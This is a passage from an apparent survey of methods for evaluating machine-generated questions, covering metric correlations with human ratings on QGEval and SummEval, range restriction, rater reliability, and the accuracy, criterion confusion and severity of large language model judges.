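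Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, wanted one model that could score several dimensions. Their metric, UniEval, puts a yes/no question about each dimension to a language model, such as whether a summary is coherent, and computes

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

The researchers trained UniEval without human ratings. They used human-written summaries as good examples and made bad ones by damaging copies, much as Xie and colleagues had done for their relevance classifier. On the SummEval summaries, UniEval's average Spearman correlation with expert ratings was 0.47, against 0.39 for the best earlier metric of its kind.

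Zhong and colleagues also trained a separate version for each dimension and compared it with all four expert ratings:

| UniEval version | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.55** | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.18 | **0.47** | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.28 | **0.43** | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.34 | **0.46** |

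The relevance version predicts coherence better than it predicts relevance, probably because the bad training examples for both dimensions contained sentences from other summaries. Zhong and colleagues replaced one sentence in each bad coherence example and several in each bad relevance example.

None of this work tested UniEval on questions. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, found that correlations from a metric's first validation often don't hold on other tasks and datasets.

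### A second set of human questions

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether metrics that compare a question with a reference score a new human-written question at least as high as a machine-written one for the same passage and answer. Their annotators wrote new questions for 748 SQuAD examples, 96 HotpotQA examples and 43 examples from educational videos.

For HotpotQA they also prepared three kinds of worse candidate. These are the average ROUGE-L scores against the original reference:

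| Candidate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| New question written by a person | 0.34 |
| Question that needs only one of the two passages | 0.26 |
| Statement that reuses the reference's words but asks nothing | 0.40 |
| Random question from the training data | 0.10 |

All five reference-based metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore (which compares word meanings as a language model represents them), gave the statements the highest average score. But they gave the random questions the lowest, so they can detect off-topic questions.

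On SQuAD, the new human questions scored 12.8 BLEU, while a fine-tuned generator scored 19.5. When the annotators wrote another question for each example after seeing which passage words the reference had used, BLEU rose to 27.4. Much of the score therefore depends on guessing the reference's choice of words, which a generator can learn from the training data.

Human raters gave the new HotpotQA questions an average total of 5.45 out of 6, higher than the 5.14 for the original references and the 2.80 for the fine-tuned generator's questions. The BLEU scores of the new questions and the generator's were almost the same, at 14.8 and 14.6.

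RQUGE gave the statements and random questions low scores, but it scored questions that needed one passage higher (0.84) than the new human-written ones that needed two (0.77). Its question-answering model probably fails more often on harder questions, which was also a problem with Xie and colleagues' answerability reward.

On 384 rated HotpotQA questions, RQUGE correlated with answerability ratings at 0.67, BERTScore at 0.27 and BLEU at 0.16. The BERTScore and BLEU correlations, though low, are probably inflated, because a quarter of the rated questions were the references themselves, which get a perfect score when compared with themselves. Nguyen and colleagues' own metric, which has a large language model answer the question step by step, reached 0.78 when that model was GPT-4o.

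### The QGEval ratings

For QGEval, Fu and colleagues took 100 passages with intended answers from SQuAD and 100 from HotpotQA. They collected 15 questions for each passage, 3,000 in total. One question per passage came from the original dataset, and the other 14 came from language models of different sizes and settings, up to GPT-4. Three postgraduate students rated every question from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions without knowing its source. They saw all 15 questions for a passage together.

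| Dimension | What a high rating means | Mean rating | Alpha, first round | Alpha, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Grammatical and well formed | 2.967 | 0.226 | 0.427 |
| Clarity | Specific and unambiguous | 2.910 | 0.375 | 0.576 |
| Conciseness | No redundant information | 2.917 | 0.515 | 0.755 |
| Relevance | Concerns key information in the passage | 2.991 | 0.233 | 0.437 |
| Consistency | Does not contradict the passage | 2.930 | 0.181 | 0.445 |
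| Answerability | The passage answers it | 2.794 | 0.354 | 0.661 |
| Answer consistency | The intended answer answers it | 2.588 | 0.559 | 0.800 |

Correlations between the human ratings of different dimensions ranged from 0.04 to 0.67. The dimensions seem better separated than in Xie and colleagues' ratings, where fluency and relevance correlated at 0.79, but some of the low correlations may arise because the ratings varied so little.

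Fu and colleagues then tested 15 automatic metrics. These are the Pearson correlations for seven of them:

| Metric | Fluency | Clarity | Conciseness | Relevance | Consistency | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
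| GPTScore | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| QRelScore | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.55 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| UniEval | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| RQUGE | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Only four correlations in the whole test fall outside −0.4 to 0.4, and all four are in this table. Two are negative correlations with conciseness. BARTScore, in the version shown here, measures the probability that a language model assigns to the question given the passage. QRelScore combines a similar measure with word matching. Copying a long stretch of the passage into the question probably raises both scores, but the annotators marked such questions down as wordy.

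BLEU again gave low scores to good questions that were worded differently from the originals. GPT-4, prompted without examples, had the lowest BLEU score of all 15 sources, although its average human rating over the seven dimensions (2.918) was slightly above that of the original questions (2.916). Large language models prompted as raters did somewhat better than these metrics on answerability, and *ErrEval* (2026) later improved their agreement with human ratings further.

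### Why RQUGE follows one dimension and not the other

RQUGE reached 0.561 on answer consistency but 0.211 on answerability. One QGEval question asks how many men Duquesne sent to relieve Saint-Pierre. The passage describes a force of 500 men led by Duquesne's commander, but the intended answer is 40, the size of a different company. The annotators gave the question 3 for answerability and 1 for answer consistency. If a question-answering model correctly answers "500", the RQUGE score is low because 500 does not match 40. That low score agrees with the annotators' rating for answer consistency but not with their rating for answerability.

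RQUGE can also give a high score to a question with a false premise. Mohammadshahi and colleagues found a score of 4.95 out of 5 for "how long is a full moon", although the passage explains that a full moon has no duration. The question-answering model presumably returned the intended answer anyway.

The averages for the 15 sources show the same split. RQUGE's averages correlate with the human averages at 0.94 for answer consistency and 0.18 for answerability. GPT-3.5 prompted without examples often ignored the intended answer and had the lowest average RQUGE. Its questions ranked last for answer consistency but sixth for answerability.

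This also resolves an apparent conflict with the metric's first validation. Mohammadshahi and colleagues told their raters to consider whether a question was consistent with the given answer when they rated "answerability". Nguyen and colleagues' raters likewise gave full marks only if the answer matched the intended one exactly. The earlier correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 should therefore be compared with 0.561, not 0.211.

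RQUGE is a reasonable candidate for checking questions that must have a particular answer, such as those in a quiz with an answer key, but it is a poor test of whether a reader can answer a question at all.

### When nearly every question is good

The low correlations for relevance are also hard to interpret because the relevance ratings vary so little. The mean is 2.991, so at most 84 of the 3,000 questions can have received less than full marks. Two of the 15 sources account for more than half of the lost marks.

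Range restriction lowers a correlation because the metric's errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect become smaller. Suppose a metric's score is a multiple of quality plus an unrelated error, and its correlation with quality over a wide range is $r_{\text{wide}}$. If we scale the scores to have a variance of 1, quality accounts for $r_{\text{wide}}^2$ of it and error for $1-r_{\text{wide}}^2$. Now let the standard deviation of quality shrink to a fraction $u$ of its former size. The part due to quality falls to $u^2r_{\text{wide}}^2$, the error stays the same, and the correlation becomes

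$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r_{\text{wide}}}{\sqrt{1-r_{\text{wide}}^2+u^2r_{\text{wide}}^2}}.$$

With $r_{\text{wide}} = 0.70$ and $u = 0.3$, this is $0.21/\sqrt{0.5541} \approx 0.28$. The metric is no less precise, but a reader who saw only 0.28 might reject it.

This is the inverse of a correction that psychologists use for selection tests. A university, for example, can compare entrance scores with later grades only for the students it admitted. In *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) attribute the correction to Thorndike and list its assumptions: the relationship is a straight line, and errors are the same size throughout the range.

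*Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided audio quality ratings into two or four ranges and found that Pearson and Spearman correlations dropped sharply within them. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) found that automatic metrics for summaries agreed with each other over the full range of scores but disagreed within the low, middle and high ranges, so the width of the range mattered more than its position.

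Given the mean, the standard deviation of relevance ratings in QGEval is at most 0.14, compared with 0.82 if the ratings were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. By the formula, a metric that correlated at 0.70 on such an even set would reach no more than about 0.16 on QGEval. UniEval's 0.153 for relevance could therefore come from a good metric, but it could equally come from a poor one tested on a more varied set than the formula assumes.

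Correcting the published values would not resolve the question. The same calculation raises GPTScore's 0.416 for relevance to 0.94, which is hard to believe for a metric that does so poorly on most other dimensions. A few dozen questions can easily shift a correlation this much. The calculation's assumptions are also doubtful, because Fu and colleagues found that UniEval's fluency scores and RQUGE's answer consistency scores were high for good questions but did not separate ratings of 1 from ratings of 2.

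The uncorrected figure may also be the one a developer needs. If a generator already writes questions like those in QGEval, the developer needs a metric that can identify the few bad ones, and good results on a more varied set would not help. The corrected figure matters more for a weaker generator, or for training that might produce questions worse than any in the test set.

Range restriction can explain part of why RQUGE's correlation is lower for answerability than for answer consistency. Fu and colleagues' significance tests between sources imply standard deviations of roughly 0.47 for answerability and 0.62 for answer consistency, a ratio of about 0.75. That reduction in spread would lower the answer consistency correlation from 0.561 to 0.45. Even a ratio of 0.6 would lower it only to 0.38, well above the 0.211 observed for answerability. The rest of the difference must have another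 cause, and the obvious candidate is the different meanings of the two ratings.

### Agreement before and after discussion

Rater noise is another possible reason for low correlations. For answerability, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.354 after the first round and 0.661 after the second, but the same three annotators had reviewed their ratings in between. They checked identical questions that had received different ratings. When two annotators agreed and the third differed by two points, the third looked at the rating again. When the three had given 1, 2 and 3, they discussed the question.

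This procedure can correct careless mistakes, but it can also raise agreement by moving a correct rating toward a wrong majority. Suppose one annotator notices that a passage does not answer a question and gives the question 1, while the other two miss this and give it 3. If the first annotator changes the score to 3, alpha rises but the reference rating becomes less accurate. The second figure therefore does not measure agreement between independent raters. Two experts later checked 100 samples and judged over 96% of the ratings correct on every dimension, which suggests that the review did little harm.

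The reliability of the final ratings probably lies between the two figures. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the formulas for averages of three raters give these noise ceilings and corrected correlations for RQUGE:

| | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Ceiling from first-round alpha | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.27 | 0.63 |
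| Ceiling from alpha after review | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.23 | 0.58 |

A perfect metric could have reached a correlation of at least 0.79 on answerability, so noise explains at most 0.21 of RQUGE's shortfall from a perfect correlation, which is also 0.79. If the second alpha is right, noise explains only 0.08 of it. Noise explains none of the difference between the two dimensions, which is 0.35 before correction and about 0.36 after it with either alpha.

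Range restriction also affects reliability itself. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses the formula

$$R_{\text{wide}} = 1-u^2(1-R_{\text{narrow}}),$$

which again assumes that the raters' errors stay the same size. The first-round alpha for relevance was only 0.233. If the annotators made errors of the same size on questions whose ratings varied 3.3 times as much ($u = 0.3$), their reliability would be 0.93. A researcher who first corrects a correlation for range and then divides by the ceiling from the narrow set would therefore count part of the same effect twice.

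## Language models as raters of named criteria, 2023 to 2026

RQUGE compares an answer with the intended one whatever the researcher wants to measure, so it tracked answer consistency better than answerability. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give ratings, is more flexible because the researcher can define the rating dimension in the prompt. In the first careful tests, however, the ratings often did not follow the definition.

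### Prompting for one dimension

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) describes the usual prompt, which contains a description of the task, a definition of one dimension with its rating scale, the text to rate, and a request for the rating. A researcher who wants ratings for fluency, relevance and answerability runs three such prompts.

G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a list of evaluation steps that the model itself writes from the definition. It then requests a number and nothing else. The final score is not the number that the model happens to produce but the average over all possible ratings, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

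$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives rating $s$. If these probabilities are not available, researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt many times. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes 20 runs at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the output is, and at 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeated runs would add almost nothing.

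Averaging repeated ratings breaks many of the ties that single ratings produce. Suppose the model rates one summary 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.2 and 3.8. With 20 runs per summary, each estimated average has a standard error of 0.13, so the estimates will usually put the two summaries in the right order.

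Many of the early tests used SummEval, the set of news summaries with expert ratings to which Xiao and colleagues applied the matrix test. Its articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail. Because the experts rated its four dimensions separately, researchers can check a judge on each one. Chiang and Lee did this with ChatGPT, averaging 20 runs per rating. These are Pearson correlations with the expert ratings:

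| What the prompt requests | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a number | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Only a number, with generated steps (G-Eval) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| A rating in any form | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Requesting analysis before the rating gave the highest correlation on three dimensions. The analysis may inform the rating, but this cannot be the only reason that explanations help. Requesting an explanation after the rating also improved all four correlations over a bare number, although a language model writes from left to right, so a later explanation cannot influence the rating. The prompt that allowed any form of answer also did better than a bare number on three dimensions, although ChatGPT mostly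 replied to it with a single number. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model which has to justify its rating tends to choose one that is easy to justify. The generated steps were less dependable, helping on three dimensions but significantly lowering the correlation for fluency.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5. Averaged over the four dimensions, the correlation was 0.40 when the model gave only a number and 0.52 when it wrote an analysis first. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the analysis-first correlation to 0.43, so averaging over varied runs contributed about as much as the analysis did. Adding five rated examples to the prompt raised the number-only correlation to 0.46 but lowered the analysis-first correlation to 0.49. GPT-4 reached 0.63.

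### Scores that follow the wrong dimension

Hu and colleagues then compared each of GPT-3.5's scores with the expert ratings of all four dimensions. Its scores for one dimension sometimes matched the experts' ratings of another dimension better, as with fluency and relevance. Its scores for different dimensions mostly correlated with each other more strongly than the experts' ratings did. In some of its written analyses, GPT-3.5 cited faults that belonged to a different dimension. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts overall, but its scores for different dimensions seemed even harder to tell apart.

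People show halo too, and SummEval's own experts barely separated coherence from relevance, so the evidence against the models is only that they show more of it. Part of that difference could come from noise in the human ratings. Suppose the true correlation between two dimensions is 0.60 for both people and the model. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.60, their observed correlation is 0.36. If averaging over 20 runs gives the model's scores a reliability of 0.95, their observed correlation is 0.57. The model would then look much worse at separating the dimensions, although it separates them as well as people do. Hu and colleagues compare the correlations without correcting for reliability.

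An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one aspect of a text and measuring which scores change. Hu and colleagues arranged 11 criteria in a tree, where grammaticality is part of fluency and fluency is part of readability. An edit should lower the score for the criterion it targets and for any broader criterion that includes it, and leave the other scores unchanged.

Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data tables, and made 18 edited versions of each, mostly with GPT-4. In one summary, Josh wants a tablet and Brian considers other brands better than Apple. An edit aimed at fluency inverts the word order ("Better than Apple are other brands"). Another, aimed at factual consistency, which they call non-contradiction, makes Apple the best brand.

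GPT-3.5 rated every version from 1 to 5 on every criterion, with analysis first and ten runs per rating. The originals scored around 5, so the largest possible drop was about 4. The table gives the average drop for five of the edits, with the targeted criterion in bold:

| Edit | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted word order | **1.30** | 1.48 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
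| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
| Deleted sentence | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

A conflicting fact lowered a text's grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although its grammar was as good as before. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for non-contradiction by 1.22. Reordering the sentences, which makes a text less coherent, barely changed the coherence score, but contradicting the source lowered it by 2.91. Some errors had less effect on unrelated scores. Unsupported details that contradicted nothing lowered the score for unsupported content by 2.17 and grammaticality by only 0.41.

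These numbers are evidence against GPT-3.5 only if the edits did not affect the other criteria. Forty annotators compared edited texts with the originals. When they worked from detailed definitions, their majority verdict matched the expected effect for 187 of the 198 combinations of edit and criterion. But the check covered edits of only four texts, so some of the other edited texts may have had unintended faults. Like GPT-3.5, the annotators failed to treat repetition as a fault of fluency, although the definition mentioned it.

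When the annotators had only the name of a criterion and no definition, their match with the expected effects fell from 94% to 77%. GPT-3.5 gave very similar ratings whether the definition was detailed or short. Even when Hu and colleagues left the criterion empty, the model reacted to grammatical errors and contradictions in much the same way. It apparently tended to mark down these two faults largely regardless of the definition.

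GPT-4 detected the targeted faults more reliably but was worse at leaving unrelated scores unchanged. Explicit instructions to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Listing the relevant errors first, or having the model check its own rating afterwards, did not solve the problem either. Leaving the source text out of the prompt may help with fluency, because a judge doesn't need the source to rate grammar and, without it, can't mark a summary down for contradicting it. Hu and colleagues included the source for every criterion and do not report trying to omit it.

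Both models date from 2023, so the sizes of these drops are not estimates for current judges. The test is easy to apply to question generation, where a developer could misspell a word in an answerable question and see whether the answerability score falls.

### Answerability scores on QGEval

For questions, the longest record is for answerability on QGEval. In 2024 Fu and colleagues tested GPT models as judges on 450 of its 3,000 questions, rating only answerability because their budget was limited. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.296 with a direct prompt and 0.356 with G-Eval. The best earlier metric on the same questions, RQUGE, reached 0.250, and GPT-3.5 did no better with either prompt.

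Fu and colleagues take the rise from 0.296 to 0.356 as support for step-by-step evaluation. With 450 questions, a 95% interval around 0.356 is about 0.27 to 0.43. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions came from only 30 passages. The evidence that GPT-4 outperforms the older metrics is stronger than the evidence that the generated steps help.

*ErrEval*, published in January 2026, addresses such judges' tendency to overrate flawed questions. In one example, a passage states that the 400 richest Americans have more wealth than half of all Americans combined. A question generator produced "How many percent of Americans are not rich?" The passage does not give this percentage, and people gave the question the lowest mark for answerability. LLaMA-3, a small open model, treated everyone outside the top 400 as not rich and judged that the passage definitely answered the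 question.

ErrEval runs a second model, an error identifier, before the judge. The identifier is a version of RoBERTa that takes the passage, the intended answer and the question, and predicts which of ten types of error are present, if any. These include bad grammar, vagueness, factual mistakes and requests for information that the passage lacks. The judge's prompt then lists only the detected errors that are relevant to the dimension being rated. For example, a mismatch with the intended answer appears in the prompt for answer consistency but not in the one for answerability. In the case above, the identifier detected that the passage lacked the information, and LLaMA-3's rating fell to match the human one.

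The identifier's first 1,800 training examples were questions that GPT-4o had written with deliberate errors. A question stayed in the set only if at least two of three language models detected the intended error with high confidence. Later rounds added real output from question generators, and people checked some of the uncertain cases. On 140 hand-labelled questions, the best version of the identifier found exactly the right set of errors 75.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o without training. The 75.7% figure is probably a little too high because the same 140 questions were also used to choose the best version.

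These are the correlations with human ratings on QGEval, first for a plain prompt with step-by-step analysis and then with the detected errors added:

| Judge | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.271 → 0.367 | 0.153 → 0.180 | 0.208 → 0.335 | 0.119 → 0.276 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.334 → 0.376 | 0.243 → 0.235 | 0.372 → 0.414 | 0.375 → 0.413 |
| GPT-4o | 0.342 → 0.355 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.325 → 0.338 | 0.512 → 0.528 |
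| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.422 → 0.428 | 0.222 → 0.227 | 0.398 → 0.460 | 0.432 → 0.533 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.460 for answerability is the highest value in this comparison. For answer consistency, even the best judge given detected errors scores below the 0.561 of RQUGE, a metric from 2022. GPT-4o improved little on any criterion. The prompt includes a warning that the error labels may be wrong, so GPT-4o may have given them less weight.

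The gains may also be smaller on questions from other sources. The identifier was trained partly on questions that BART, T5 and Flan-T5 models generated from SQuAD and HotpotQA passages. Models from these three families also generated the questions for ten of QGEval's 15 sources. On SimQG, a smaller set of rated questions, the average improvement across the four judges was 4.5%, compared with 13.2% on QGEval.

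### What error labels can and cannot fix

With a plain prompt, LLaMA-3 gave full marks to 83.7% of the questions that people had rated 2 or lower for answerability. With the detected errors, this share fell to 71.7%. For answer consistency, it fell from 93.5% to 81.3%. These are clear improvements, but most flawed questions still received full marks.

The labels left 97.6% of the already correct ratings unchanged and lowered about 2%. Because good questions are far more common than flawed ones, that 2% can still be a lot of questions. If these rates held for answerability and fewer than about one question in seven were flawed, the correct ratings that the labels lowered would outnumber the flawed questions they newly caught. A developer who plans to discard every question rated below full marks should count both the good questions lost and the flawed ones caught.

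A pilot with 300 QGEval questions tested how much better error detection could help by giving LLaMA-3 human error labels instead of the identifier's. Its average correlation over all seven dimensions was 0.293 without labels, 0.462 with the identifier's labels and 0.504 with the human ones, so the identifier had already achieved about four fifths of the possible gain. Perfect error detection would still have left the correlation at 0.504, so most of the remaining gap comes from how the judge turns errors into ratings, or from noise and lack of variation in the ratings themselves. Even 0.504 may overstate the benefit of perfect detection, because labelling an error by hand already involves some of the judgement needed to rate the question.

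All four judges are now old, and nobody appears to have published QGEval results for newer models, so 0.460 may not be the limit for current models.

*Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-5.4 and student annotators on 100 generated questions about images. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.358, for how much of the image a question draws on, to 0.662, for how much interpretation it requires. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the lower value is about 0.17 to 0.52. These dimensions describe how demanding a question is, so they are only loosely related to answerability.

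Agreement between language-model judges cannot replace human ratings. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.275 for LLaMA-3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B, while the two models correlated with each other at 0.531. Both models also gave higher scores than people did on average, so a shared tendency to overrate flawed texts may explain some of their agreement.

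### Answerability as a yes/no fact

Judges appear to do much better when answerability is a yes-or-no question. SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD, all written to resemble answerable ones. Each question has a flag for whether its passage contains the answer. Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared judges' ratings with this flag on 500 questions in their paper on *RAGalyst*, a system that generates and checks test questions for specialised documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a Spearman correlation of 0.752, and eight other models ranged from 0.436 to 0.749.

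For two yes/no variables, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are identical. If half the questions were unanswerable and the judge made as many mistakes on those as on the answerable ones, a correlation of 0.752 would mean it was right 88% of the time.

ErrEval's four judges allow a direct comparison, because *ErrEval* also includes a test on 1,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. It gives precision $P$ (the share of the questions with a given verdict that deserve it) and recall $R$ (the share of the questions deserving a verdict that get it), each averaged over the two verdicts. The correlation follows from them:

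$$r = \sqrt{(2P-1)(2R-1)}.$$

With plain prompts, the results are as follows:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, SQuAD 2.0 | Correlation, SQuAD 2.0 | Correlation, QGEval answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.5% | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 62.9% | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Every judge does better on SQuAD 2.0, and GPT-4o drops from first place to third on QGEval. Much of its fall from 0.69 to 0.33 could come from the mix of questions. Suppose a judge is right about 84.7% of the answerable questions and 84.7% of the unanswerable ones, which is GPT-4o's average recall. If $a$ is this share, $u$ the share of unanswerable questions, and $q = a(1-u)+(1-a)u$ the share that the judge calls answerable, then

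$$r = (2a-1)\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

With $u = 0.5$, this gives a correlation of 0.69. The average answerability rating in QGEval is 2.794 out of 3, which corresponds to about 10% unanswerable questions if each of those got a 1 and all others got a 3. With $u = 0.1$, the correlation falls to 0.50, although the judge is as accurate as before. Noise in the human ratings would lower it further, to between 0.40 and 0.46, given the ceilings of 0.79 to 0.92 worked out earlier.

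That leaves a smaller gap to the measured 0.33. Partly answerable questions are a likely reason for this gap, because a yes/no flag cannot represent them. The faults also differ, since the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are mostly well-written questions about missing information, while a machine-written question may be so vague that raters disagree about what it means.

The same calculation shows why a judge with a correlation of 0.7 on a balanced test may do poorly in practice. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, this judge would reject 22% of all questions, and only 38% of the rejected ones would be unanswerable. That may be acceptable for a developer who can easily generate more questions, but not for a teacher who wants to know which questions to repair.

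RAGalyst uses its judge as such a filter, discarding generated questions that fail the answerability check. In a test on COVID-19 articles, the remaining questions scored 0.994 for answerability, while questions by human experts on the same subject scored 0.620. This is weak evidence of which questions are better, because the generated questions had already passed the test that produced the score. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had a correlation of 0.700 with the SQuAD 2.0 flag, so some of the experts' questions probably failed by mistake.

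### How often researchers check their judges

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025.

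Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37.4%) compared it with human ratings. The figure of under 8% in the paper's summary is also correct, but it is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which did not use an LLM judge. In a sample of 90 papers, the automatic extraction agreed with human readers on this point 88.9% of the time, so the exact count could be somewhat different.

Another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human raters but did not compare them. In about three quarters of these, both rated at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers may already have had the data to compare them. After adjustment for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so LLM judges have not simply replaced human raters.

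When researchers compared language models' ratings with human ratings, agreement depended on the criterion. In 70 papers that people read in full, median correlations were moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. A halo effect would produce this pattern, since a judge that rates every criterion by its general impression should do best on overall quality. Range restriction could also explain the low correlations for fluency, because recent models rarely write ungrammatical text and so fluency scores vary little.

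Some researchers rely on agreement figures from other people's work. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate fluency, relevance and answerability, citing an agreement rate above 80% on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, and a correlation of 0.7 from an earlier study of question generation. Neither figure was measured with this judge on these questions. The judge rated 91% of the human-written questions answerable, against 72% and 76% for two generators. The true gap would be larger if the judge made random mistakes at the same rate on all the questions, and smaller if it misread machine-written questions more often. A few hundred human ratings of the same questions could distinguish the two cases.

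## Severity, version changes and correction with human labels, 2025 to 2026

When researchers do compare an LLM judge with people, they usually publish a correlation, which stays the same however strict or lenient the judge is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how large these differences in strictness can be. The study concerns school essays, not generated questions, but its design is unusually thorough. Every judge scored every essay three times, and Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores.

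### Twelve judges on the same essays

The 2,377 essays came from two collections. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, with up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The 1,400 English essays came from ASAP, in which two trained raters had scored each essay. Twelve judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays, and eleven of them also scored the English ones.

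On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56. Their average scores, however, ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, a span of 219 points out of 1,000. The table shows six of the judges. RMSE is the root mean squared error, which combines a judge's constant offset with its other errors:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{mean error})^2 + (\text{standard deviation of errors})^2.$$

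| Judge | Correlation | Mean error | RMSE | RMSE without the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 180 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their average scores differ by 149 points. The last column, calculated from the formula, reverses much of the order. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error before its offset is removed and the smallest afterward, so strictness is not a good reason to reject a judge if a developer can correct for it.

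The human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not document their raters, so it is uncertain how strict the judges are in absolute terms, but the 219-point gap between them does not depend on the human scores. The English essays provide a better comparison with people. On those essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Because this compares the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

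Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the scoring guide, the judges' order from strict to lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.89) but changed more in English ($\tau$ of 0.56). An offset measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

The offset can also vary with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Noise in the human scores would produce some of this pattern, because an essay with a very low human score has often been scored too low by chance. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one rater's score and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay tasks, but they did not on the third and expanded it on the fourth.

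Repeated scoring didn't solve these problems. Nine of the twelve judges met the usual consistency threshold with one call, and the other three needed two. But even when three calls were averaged, the best judge's error was smaller than the error between the two trained raters on only one of the four English tasks.

### New versions of the same judge

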